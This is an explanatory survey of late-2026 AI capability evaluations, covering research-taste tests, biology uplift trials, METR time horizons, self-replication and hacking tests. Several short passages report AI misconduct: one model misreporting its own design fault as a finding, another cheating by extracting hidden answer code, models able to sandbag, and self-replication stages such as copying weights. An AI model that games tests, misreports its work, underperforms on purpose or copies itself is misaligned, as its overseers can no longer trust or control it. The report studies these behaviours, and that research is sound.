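Some decisions produce easily scored results within hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments on eight problems from AI research, such as selecting the data for training a language model. The tested model describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI system writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. Every participant uses the same system, which keeps differences in programming skill largely out of the comparison. The model then interprets the results and decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip or five days have passed.

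The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two tackled each problem with the same coding system and the same limits, and the best attempt on each problem became the human baseline. For models near human level, the main score is the compute multiplier:

M = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

C is the computing time needed to reach a given score, and s is the final score of whichever side did worse. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, M is 2.

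Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final results relative to the experts', ignoring computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months, without a similar acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved mainly at reaching a good result quickly.

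TasteVal tests a large part of judgement: deciding what to try under uncertainty, learning from the result, and giving up on a poor idea. It leaves out choosing which problem deserves attention. Its problems also have a clear measure of progress and no opponent who changes plans in response.

Having that measure seems to matter. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the models had to judge their own progress, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance. The experts also never attempted this harder version, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with people working under the same conditions. Another weakness in the transcripts was that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored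 any single improvement smaller than that. An adviser that rarely checked for such variation might take one quiet month as proof that a ceasefire policy was working.

Models did much worse on a different test of AI research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that they had not seen. The models' best efforts achieved 15 percent of the published technique's gains. So far the test covers only one human invention, but it requires original ideas, unlike TasteVal's problems. Neither the models nor the experts in TasteVal submitted a solution with a newly invented component.

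### Grading work by hand

Human graders can assess work that no program can score. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own office and judged the results by the standards it applies to staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round in which six models were given 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

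The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that involved judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low output limit for the models it was testing that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities instead of a fault in its own design. A policy analyst who made the same error might mistake missing intelligence for a change in the enemy's behaviour.

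Epoch ran another round in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees' work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of general AI ability.

A foreign ministry could copy the method by having experienced officials grade AI-written memos without knowing who wrote them. The officials would check whether each memo states its assumptions, considers the serious options and explains how the other side might respond. They would not need a record of what happened afterwards, but the test would measure only their view of the analysis, and a memo could satisfy all of them and still recommend a policy that fails. Epoch's own scores are similarly limited because they reflect one organisation's standards on a small number of tasks.

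### Conditional forecasts and games

Conditional forecasts supply the P(o | a) in the formula for expected value, and AI systems have done worse on them than on ordinary forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a related test with better feedback. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the TasteVal problems. The models saw a description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments from the same run and their scores.

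A forecaster who always predicted the previous score would have an average error of 0.608, on a scale where 1 is the typical change between one experiment and the next. Because training and scoring vary randomly, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, they would close 90 percent of it by about October 2030, a much slower pace than the recent growth in the compute multiplier.

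All of these experiments had already been run, so every prediction could be checked against a result. Governments carry out only one of the policies they consider, so forecasts about the others can never be checked. Even with perfect forecasts of each policy's effects, officials would still have to decide how much they value each outcome.

Games also give fast, clear results. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. The game rewards planning many steps ahead with incomplete information. But its opponents follow set rules and a player can try again after losing, whereas a government may get only one attempt against rivals who study its habits.

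Simpler games have solutions that a tester can calculate in advance. Suppose a laboratory that secretly breaks an agreement gains 10 if it is not inspected and loses 40 if it is, because inspections always detect cheating. If the probability of inspection is p, the laboratory's average gain from cheating is 10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p, which falls to zero when p = 0.2. A model that recommends inspecting 5 percent of the time is clearly wrong, because the laboratory would still gain on average by cheating. A tester could write thousands of these puzzles with new numbers, so that no model could have memorised the answers.

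The puzzles would test whether a model can reason about an opponent's incentives, which is part of strategic judgement. But the question states the values of 10 and 40, whereas a government in a real negotiation over inspections has to estimate how much the other side would gain by cheating, which the other side has good reason to hide.

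## Biology tests and laboratory trials

Biology is easier to grade than strategic judgement, because many questions have known answers and laboratory samples can be checked against a specification. AI models overtook experts on one set of written questions in early 2024 and have since overtaken them on written tests of laboratory advice. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, which used mid-2025 models, beginners with AI completed a demanding set of tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet.

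To cause mass harm, an attacker would have to know what to do, plan it, fix whatever went wrong and do the work by hand, while obtaining materials and avoiding detection. Knowledge tests cover only the first of these steps. Laboratory trials come closer to testing what an attack requires, but they leave out obtaining materials and avoiding detection.

### Knowledge questions

The UK AI Security Institute keeps a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on subjects such as designing experiments and interpreting the output of scientific software. Experts scored 38 percent. A model first beat that score in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than the experts in relative terms, or about 61 percent of the marks (0.38 × 1.6). Because the questions are private, models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

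In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a researcher with a doctorate can give. The institute published these figures in December 2025, and EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* repeated the findings in October 2026.

### Written protocols and designs

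A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for an experiment. The institute grades AI-written protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and the institute confirmed in a laboratory that a selection of them were feasible. A model writes a protocol in seconds, while an expert needs several hours.

The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate this implies with AI depends on the internet group's rate. It would be about 54 percent if the internet group's rate were 20 percent, and about 9 percent if that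 rate were 2 percent.

Models did worse at designing plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. Given general instructions, by late 2025 they could find the necessary sequences in online databases, but they still failed to produce a complete design because they made mistakes such as joining the sequences in the wrong order. Even so, the institute thinks AI help might cut this work from weeks to days.

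The institute's newer biology research, from October 2026, concerns specialised AI tools that predict protein structures or design molecules. Some developers withhold details of these tools to limit misuse, which works only if outsiders cannot rebuild them. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether coding agents can do so, which the institute built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In the accompanying paper, *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents without internet access had to write and train such tools from limited information. They reproduced selected functions well, but none clearly reproduced the most complex tools. Some agents may have partly memorised published designs, so the results may overstate how well they could rebuild a tool whose details had been withheld.

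### Troubleshooting advice

Experiments often fail even when the protocol is sound, and a beginner may not know why. A model first beat experts on the institute's written troubleshooting questions in mid-2024. By late 2025, every leading model the institute tested did so, and the best scored a little over 80 percent, compared with the experts' 44 percent. Models did not beat experts on questions with photographs until mid-2025.

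In the Virology Capabilities Test, virologists and models answer similar questions about practical laboratory problems. The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model, OpenAI's o3, answered 43.8 percent of its questions correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists in their own specialities. It outscored 94 percent of the virologists.

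The virologists' score looks low partly because of how the test is marked. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a person must identify all the true ones to get credit. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 78 percent of the time, independently, gets the whole question right 0.78⁶ ≈ 23 percent of the time. Someone who is right about each statement 87 percent of the time gets 0.87⁶ ≈ 43 percent. A model could therefore double the experts' score with a much smaller advantage on each statement.

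### Novices at a computer

A model's score doesn't show what a beginner could do with its help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Some worked with several leading models and others with only the internet, for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

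Novices with AI were still usually wrong. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* puts their accuracy at about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Only ten novices answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it.

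The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Some novices must have ignored good advice or worded their requests poorly. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate what its users will achieve, at least until they learn to use it better.

### Novices in a laboratory

Early laboratory studies were very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a marker protein, with or without an AI model. The difference between the two groups was not significant, but a study that small could detect only a very large effect.

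The nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus not known to cause disease, and were given goals, an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

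The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), and five without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it (the 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62).

Other measures suggested a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger (79.7 against 62.5 percent) and statistically significant. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks. After seeing how few people had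 succeeded, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but weak evidence that the models had no effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. A standard two-sided test would need roughly 320 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

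The UK AI Security Institute reports more worrying results from its internal studies. It says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model to consult, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. But more determined novices may have been more likely both to ask questions and to succeed. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. The institute's public summary also gives no sample sizes, so the Active Site trial should carry more weight.

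### What forecasters expected

The Active Site result surprised the people who had forecast it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how many novices would complete the core tasks. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
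| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress, but here they overestimated how much AI would help. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it was to learn.

The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3 percent before they learned the trial's result. In a later survey of 65 of them, the median was 0.2 percent, and 30 had not changed their forecast. If a future trial found 25 percent success with AI and 5 percent without, the median forecaster would put the risk at 0.7 percent. They expected only 7 percent of the group using AI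 to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. Nobody seems to have published a repeat.

### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and that text may convey badly. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users became less convinced over the weeks that the models had helped them. Even so, more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a defence.

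Bad advice explains more of the failures than the trial's first analysis suggested. In the DNA-assembly task, that analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so most failures appeared to happen during the lab work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many people had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones, and that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked.

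Of the 29 people who chose the correct materials, 12 succeeded at the bench, or 41 percent, compared with 12 out of 56, or 21 percent, when those who chose incorrectly are included. The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so the others might not have done as well with a correct plan. But choosing the materials took no manual skill, and the models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better, so the trial's result may already be out of date for choosing materials.

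Results also depend on who is using the model. Experts write most test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant facts. A beginner may not know which facts are relevant or recognise a wrong answer. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, but a determined attacker might practise for much longer.

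The trial made other parts of the work easier than in reality. Participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying out one project from start to finish. The trial therefore has errors in both directions, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect.

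Both laboratory trials tested beginners. Trained biologists have less to learn, but they can spot a wrong answer and already know how to handle the equipment, so AI might help them achieve results they could not reach before. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents to try far more designs than they could alone. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

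### Developers' thresholds and precautionary ratings

AI companies set thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger protection against misuse. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had not established that it had. Anthropic's trials with novices had found notable uplift, which Zhang and colleagues say contributed to the decision. They note that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants.

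In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, its rating for systems that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and had applied the rating as a precaution.

These decisions follow from how companies used to argue that their models were safe. While a model scored below experts on biology tests, its developer could say that it was unlikely to replace an expert's help. That argument no longer worked once models outscored the experts. But the Active Site trial shows that a high score does not prove that a model can help someone build a weapon, so the company can neither confirm nor rule out the risk. If the possible harm is large enough, it makes sense to add safeguards even when the company thinks the model probably can't provide that help.

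A laboratory trial could reduce the uncertainty, but it can rarely be finished before a model is released. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the trial. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards can take months to develop.

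Developers' reports from 2026 still depend heavily on written work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's tests, includes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. None of the plans was fully viable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another new model, gives results for only the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, omitting 172 of the 279 questions because they require images. Experts scored 21.1 percent on the text questions.

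An ASL-3 or "High" rating therefore marks when a company could no longer rule out a danger. The dangerous ability may arrive later, or may have arrived earlier if the tests missed it. The laboratory evidence from summer 2025 does not support treating May 2025 as the month when AI became able to help beginners make weapons, and doing so would put biology too far ahead of the coordination skills.

The safeguards that come with these ratings make misuse harder. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to get past the older system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the newer one's. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. Protection was less consistent in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting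 information that could be misused.

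## Long software and research tasks

An AI agent can do computer work itself, whereas a beginner who gets laboratory advice from an AI system still has to do the work by hand. The danger from agents therefore depends partly on how much they can finish before they need a person. METR measures this by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. For the best public models, that time rose from about four minutes in March 2023 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. Nearly all the tasks involve software and have answers that a program can check. Models do worse on work that someone has to judge.

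### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The method has four steps:

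1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
2. Each model attempts every task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
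4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and usually the length at which it crosses 80 percent too.

The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model makes 18 attempts at tasks of each of four lengths, with these invented results:

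| Task length | Successes | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 89% | 8 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 67% | 2 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 33% | 1/2 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 11% | 1/8 |

The odds fall by a factor of four each time the tasks become four times longer, so β is 1 and the odds are h/t. The odds are 2 at one hour, so h is two hours. An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4, which the curve reaches at 30 minutes. For 99 percent, the curve gives about 73 seconds, far below the shortest task in the example. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

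The gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is large for real models too. Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model in the original paper.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

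### From four minutes to 27 hours

In January 2026, METR recalculated its estimates with a larger set of tasks. The table shows some of the results and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which followed soon after.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
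| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every 212 days between 2019 and early 2025. With the larger set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In its report of 20 November 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Growth therefore seems to have sped up around 2024 and stayed fast, with no clear further speed-up in 2026. Epoch AI found a similar change in several other measures around the time companies released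 the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues extended the original trend and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon starts at 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in about September 2027.

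METR had to keep replacing its tasks because the models were solving too many of them. METR can place the 50 percent point on the curve only if a model fails some tasks and completes others. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The January update raised this to 31, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already describes the larger set as nearly saturated.

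When METR's test saturates, the upper end of the confidence interval rises sharply, as it did for Opus 4.6. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved that model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. Recent models' estimates were also more sensitive to errors in the analysis. In March 2026, METR said that correcting one mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered their horizons by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older models. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

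Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for such work, since many would have to quit their jobs to do it.

The November report used new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and on these the public models reached up to 27 hours. That is little more than double the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6 nine months earlier, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced about 68 hours. Because the tasks were different and the earlier estimate was very uncertain, the two figures should not be placed on the same trend line, and the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown.

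The same problem makes forecasts hard to grade. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra, who works at METR, considered it much too conservative. The November figure looks close to the prediction, but a model that reaches 27 hours on the new tasks might have scored higher on the old ones.

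### What could make a horizon misleading

The longest tasks matter most for ranking the strongest models, but they have the weakest data on how long people take. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

Equal increases in task length are also not equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress in the year or two after GPT-4 was in this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown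 exponentially, but their result suggests that the early gains were smaller than they look on METR's chart.

METR rates the length of a task by timing skilled people who are new to the project. When it tried this on real problems in its own software, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the software. At those ratios, a task rated at eight hours might take someone who already knows the project between 27 and 96 minutes.

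Real work is also messier than the tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as unclear goals or a changing environment. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each extra feature lowered success rates by roughly 8 percent, after adjusting for task length. However, models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, so messiness may delay their progress on real work without stopping it.

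Automatic scoring can give credit for poor work. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests on SWE-bench Verified. Models can also cheat. In tests in June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one case the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

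Companies' own records suggest that horizons on everyday work are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extended METR's trend using a general index of AI ability and compared the results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These horizons were not measured by METR, and part of the gap may come from whose time each organisation counts. If the companies count the time of employees who know the project, METR's five- to 18-fold ratio would explain much of the gap. The rest would still be a reason to expect models to perform worse at everyday work than on tests.

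### Tests of AI research

METR pays special attention to AI research because systems that can do it could speed up the development of their successors and of any dangerous abilities those successors have. In the November report, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

Models did worse on tasks where success was hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Models still made some progress on the design task, where METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier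 were clearly below it.

Measuring how much AI speeds up human researchers has become harder. In a randomised trial by METR, early-2025 models slowed down experienced programmers. A follow-up suggested that newer models make programmers faster, but METR no longer considers the method reliable. Some programmers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, because they did not want to do that work without AI. The follow-up therefore missed some of the work that AI helps with most. Many programmers now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task a less useful measure.

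In October 2026, METR used confidential information from inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was making AI progress. Its estimate was about twice the company's historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to three times plausible. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They now expect that in 2027 an AI company would probably rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI researchers, unless someone deliberately slows development.

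Outsiders cannot check the estimate behind this forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was also considerably uncertain about how to interpret what it saw.

### Self-replication tests

Results from the UK AI Security Institute's own software tasks broadly agree with METR's. On tasks of an hour or more, the best models' success rate had passed 40 percent by mid-2025, up from under 5 percent in late 2023. The institute used experts' estimates of task length instead of timing people.

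The institute's self-replication tests cover four stages: obtaining computing power, getting hold of the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. On 11 of these simplified tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60 percent. They were best at getting money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and maintain access to it.

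If a model had an independent 60 percent chance of success at each of the four stages of a real attempt, it would complete all four 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). The institute had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously. These figures stop in 2025. The time horizons METR measures have grown severalfold since then, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

A model could also hide such skills by deliberately doing badly on a test. The institute found that some models can do this when told to, but by late 2025 it had not caught any doing so unprompted. The risk may be growing, because METR's researchers found in November 2026 that recent models are getting better at distinguishing tests of their behaviour from tests of their abilities.

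### What autonomy adds

Autonomy makes other dangerous abilities easier to use because it removes people from the work. Someone planning a large attack normally has to recruit skilled helpers, any of whom might refuse or go to the police. An agent that can do days of skilled work replaces some of those helpers, and one person can run many copies of it. Even when nobody intends harm, a model that misunderstands its instructions can do more damage in a day of unsupervised work than in one answer that a person reads first.

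The same ability would help a small country's delegation at a treaty conference. Agents could trace how each clause changed between drafts, compare every proposal with the government's position, and build software to check later whether members are complying. Few small delegations have the staff to do all this.

But coordination may benefit less, because much of it is hard to check. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeds. This works best when a program can check the result. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since 2024 may therefore not extend far beyond subjects such as programming and mathematics. A break-in is easy to check because the agent either reaches the protected file or does not. If developers keep training mainly on checkable tasks, longer horizons will probably help hackers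 before mediators and policy advisers.

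## Hacking tasks and simulated networks

In 2023, the best AI models failed more than 90% of hacking tasks suited to a junior security worker. In November 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a hardened simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help. But nobody was defending the network, and the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse.

Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which uses both short tasks and cyber ranges. A short task tests a single skill. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model must carry out a whole attack, so completing one shows that the model can combine skills over many hours and recover when something fails.

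### Short tasks

In a typical short task, a model must find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. AISI has 96 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert. It compares models over time on a subset of 70, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down by level. Only eight of the 70 are expert tasks, so solving one more raises a model's expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

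AI models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to about 50 percent in 2025, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

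The apprentice and expert results should not be plotted on one curve, because AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at an apprentice task and up to 50 million per attempt at an expert one. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a higher limit lets it work longer and try more ideas.

### A shorter doubling time

AISI also estimates a time horizon for hacking, using a method similar to METR's but focusing on 80 percent success. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

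In November 2025, the institute estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months at the same success rate.

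This agreement suggests that hacking ability grows with general software skill. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, arising without special training. If so, developers will find it hard to improve coding agents without also making them better at hacking, which would be consistent with von Neumann's argument about intertwined technologies.

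Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the February trend. The suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and it also completed the sixth every time when AISI removed the token limit.

Going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate, but Mythos Preview came out only about half a year after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the strongest models at hacking, so some of the jump was a difference between models rather than growth over time. AISI could not tell whether the two newer models marked a faster trend or a single break from the old one.

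### Tests that became too easy

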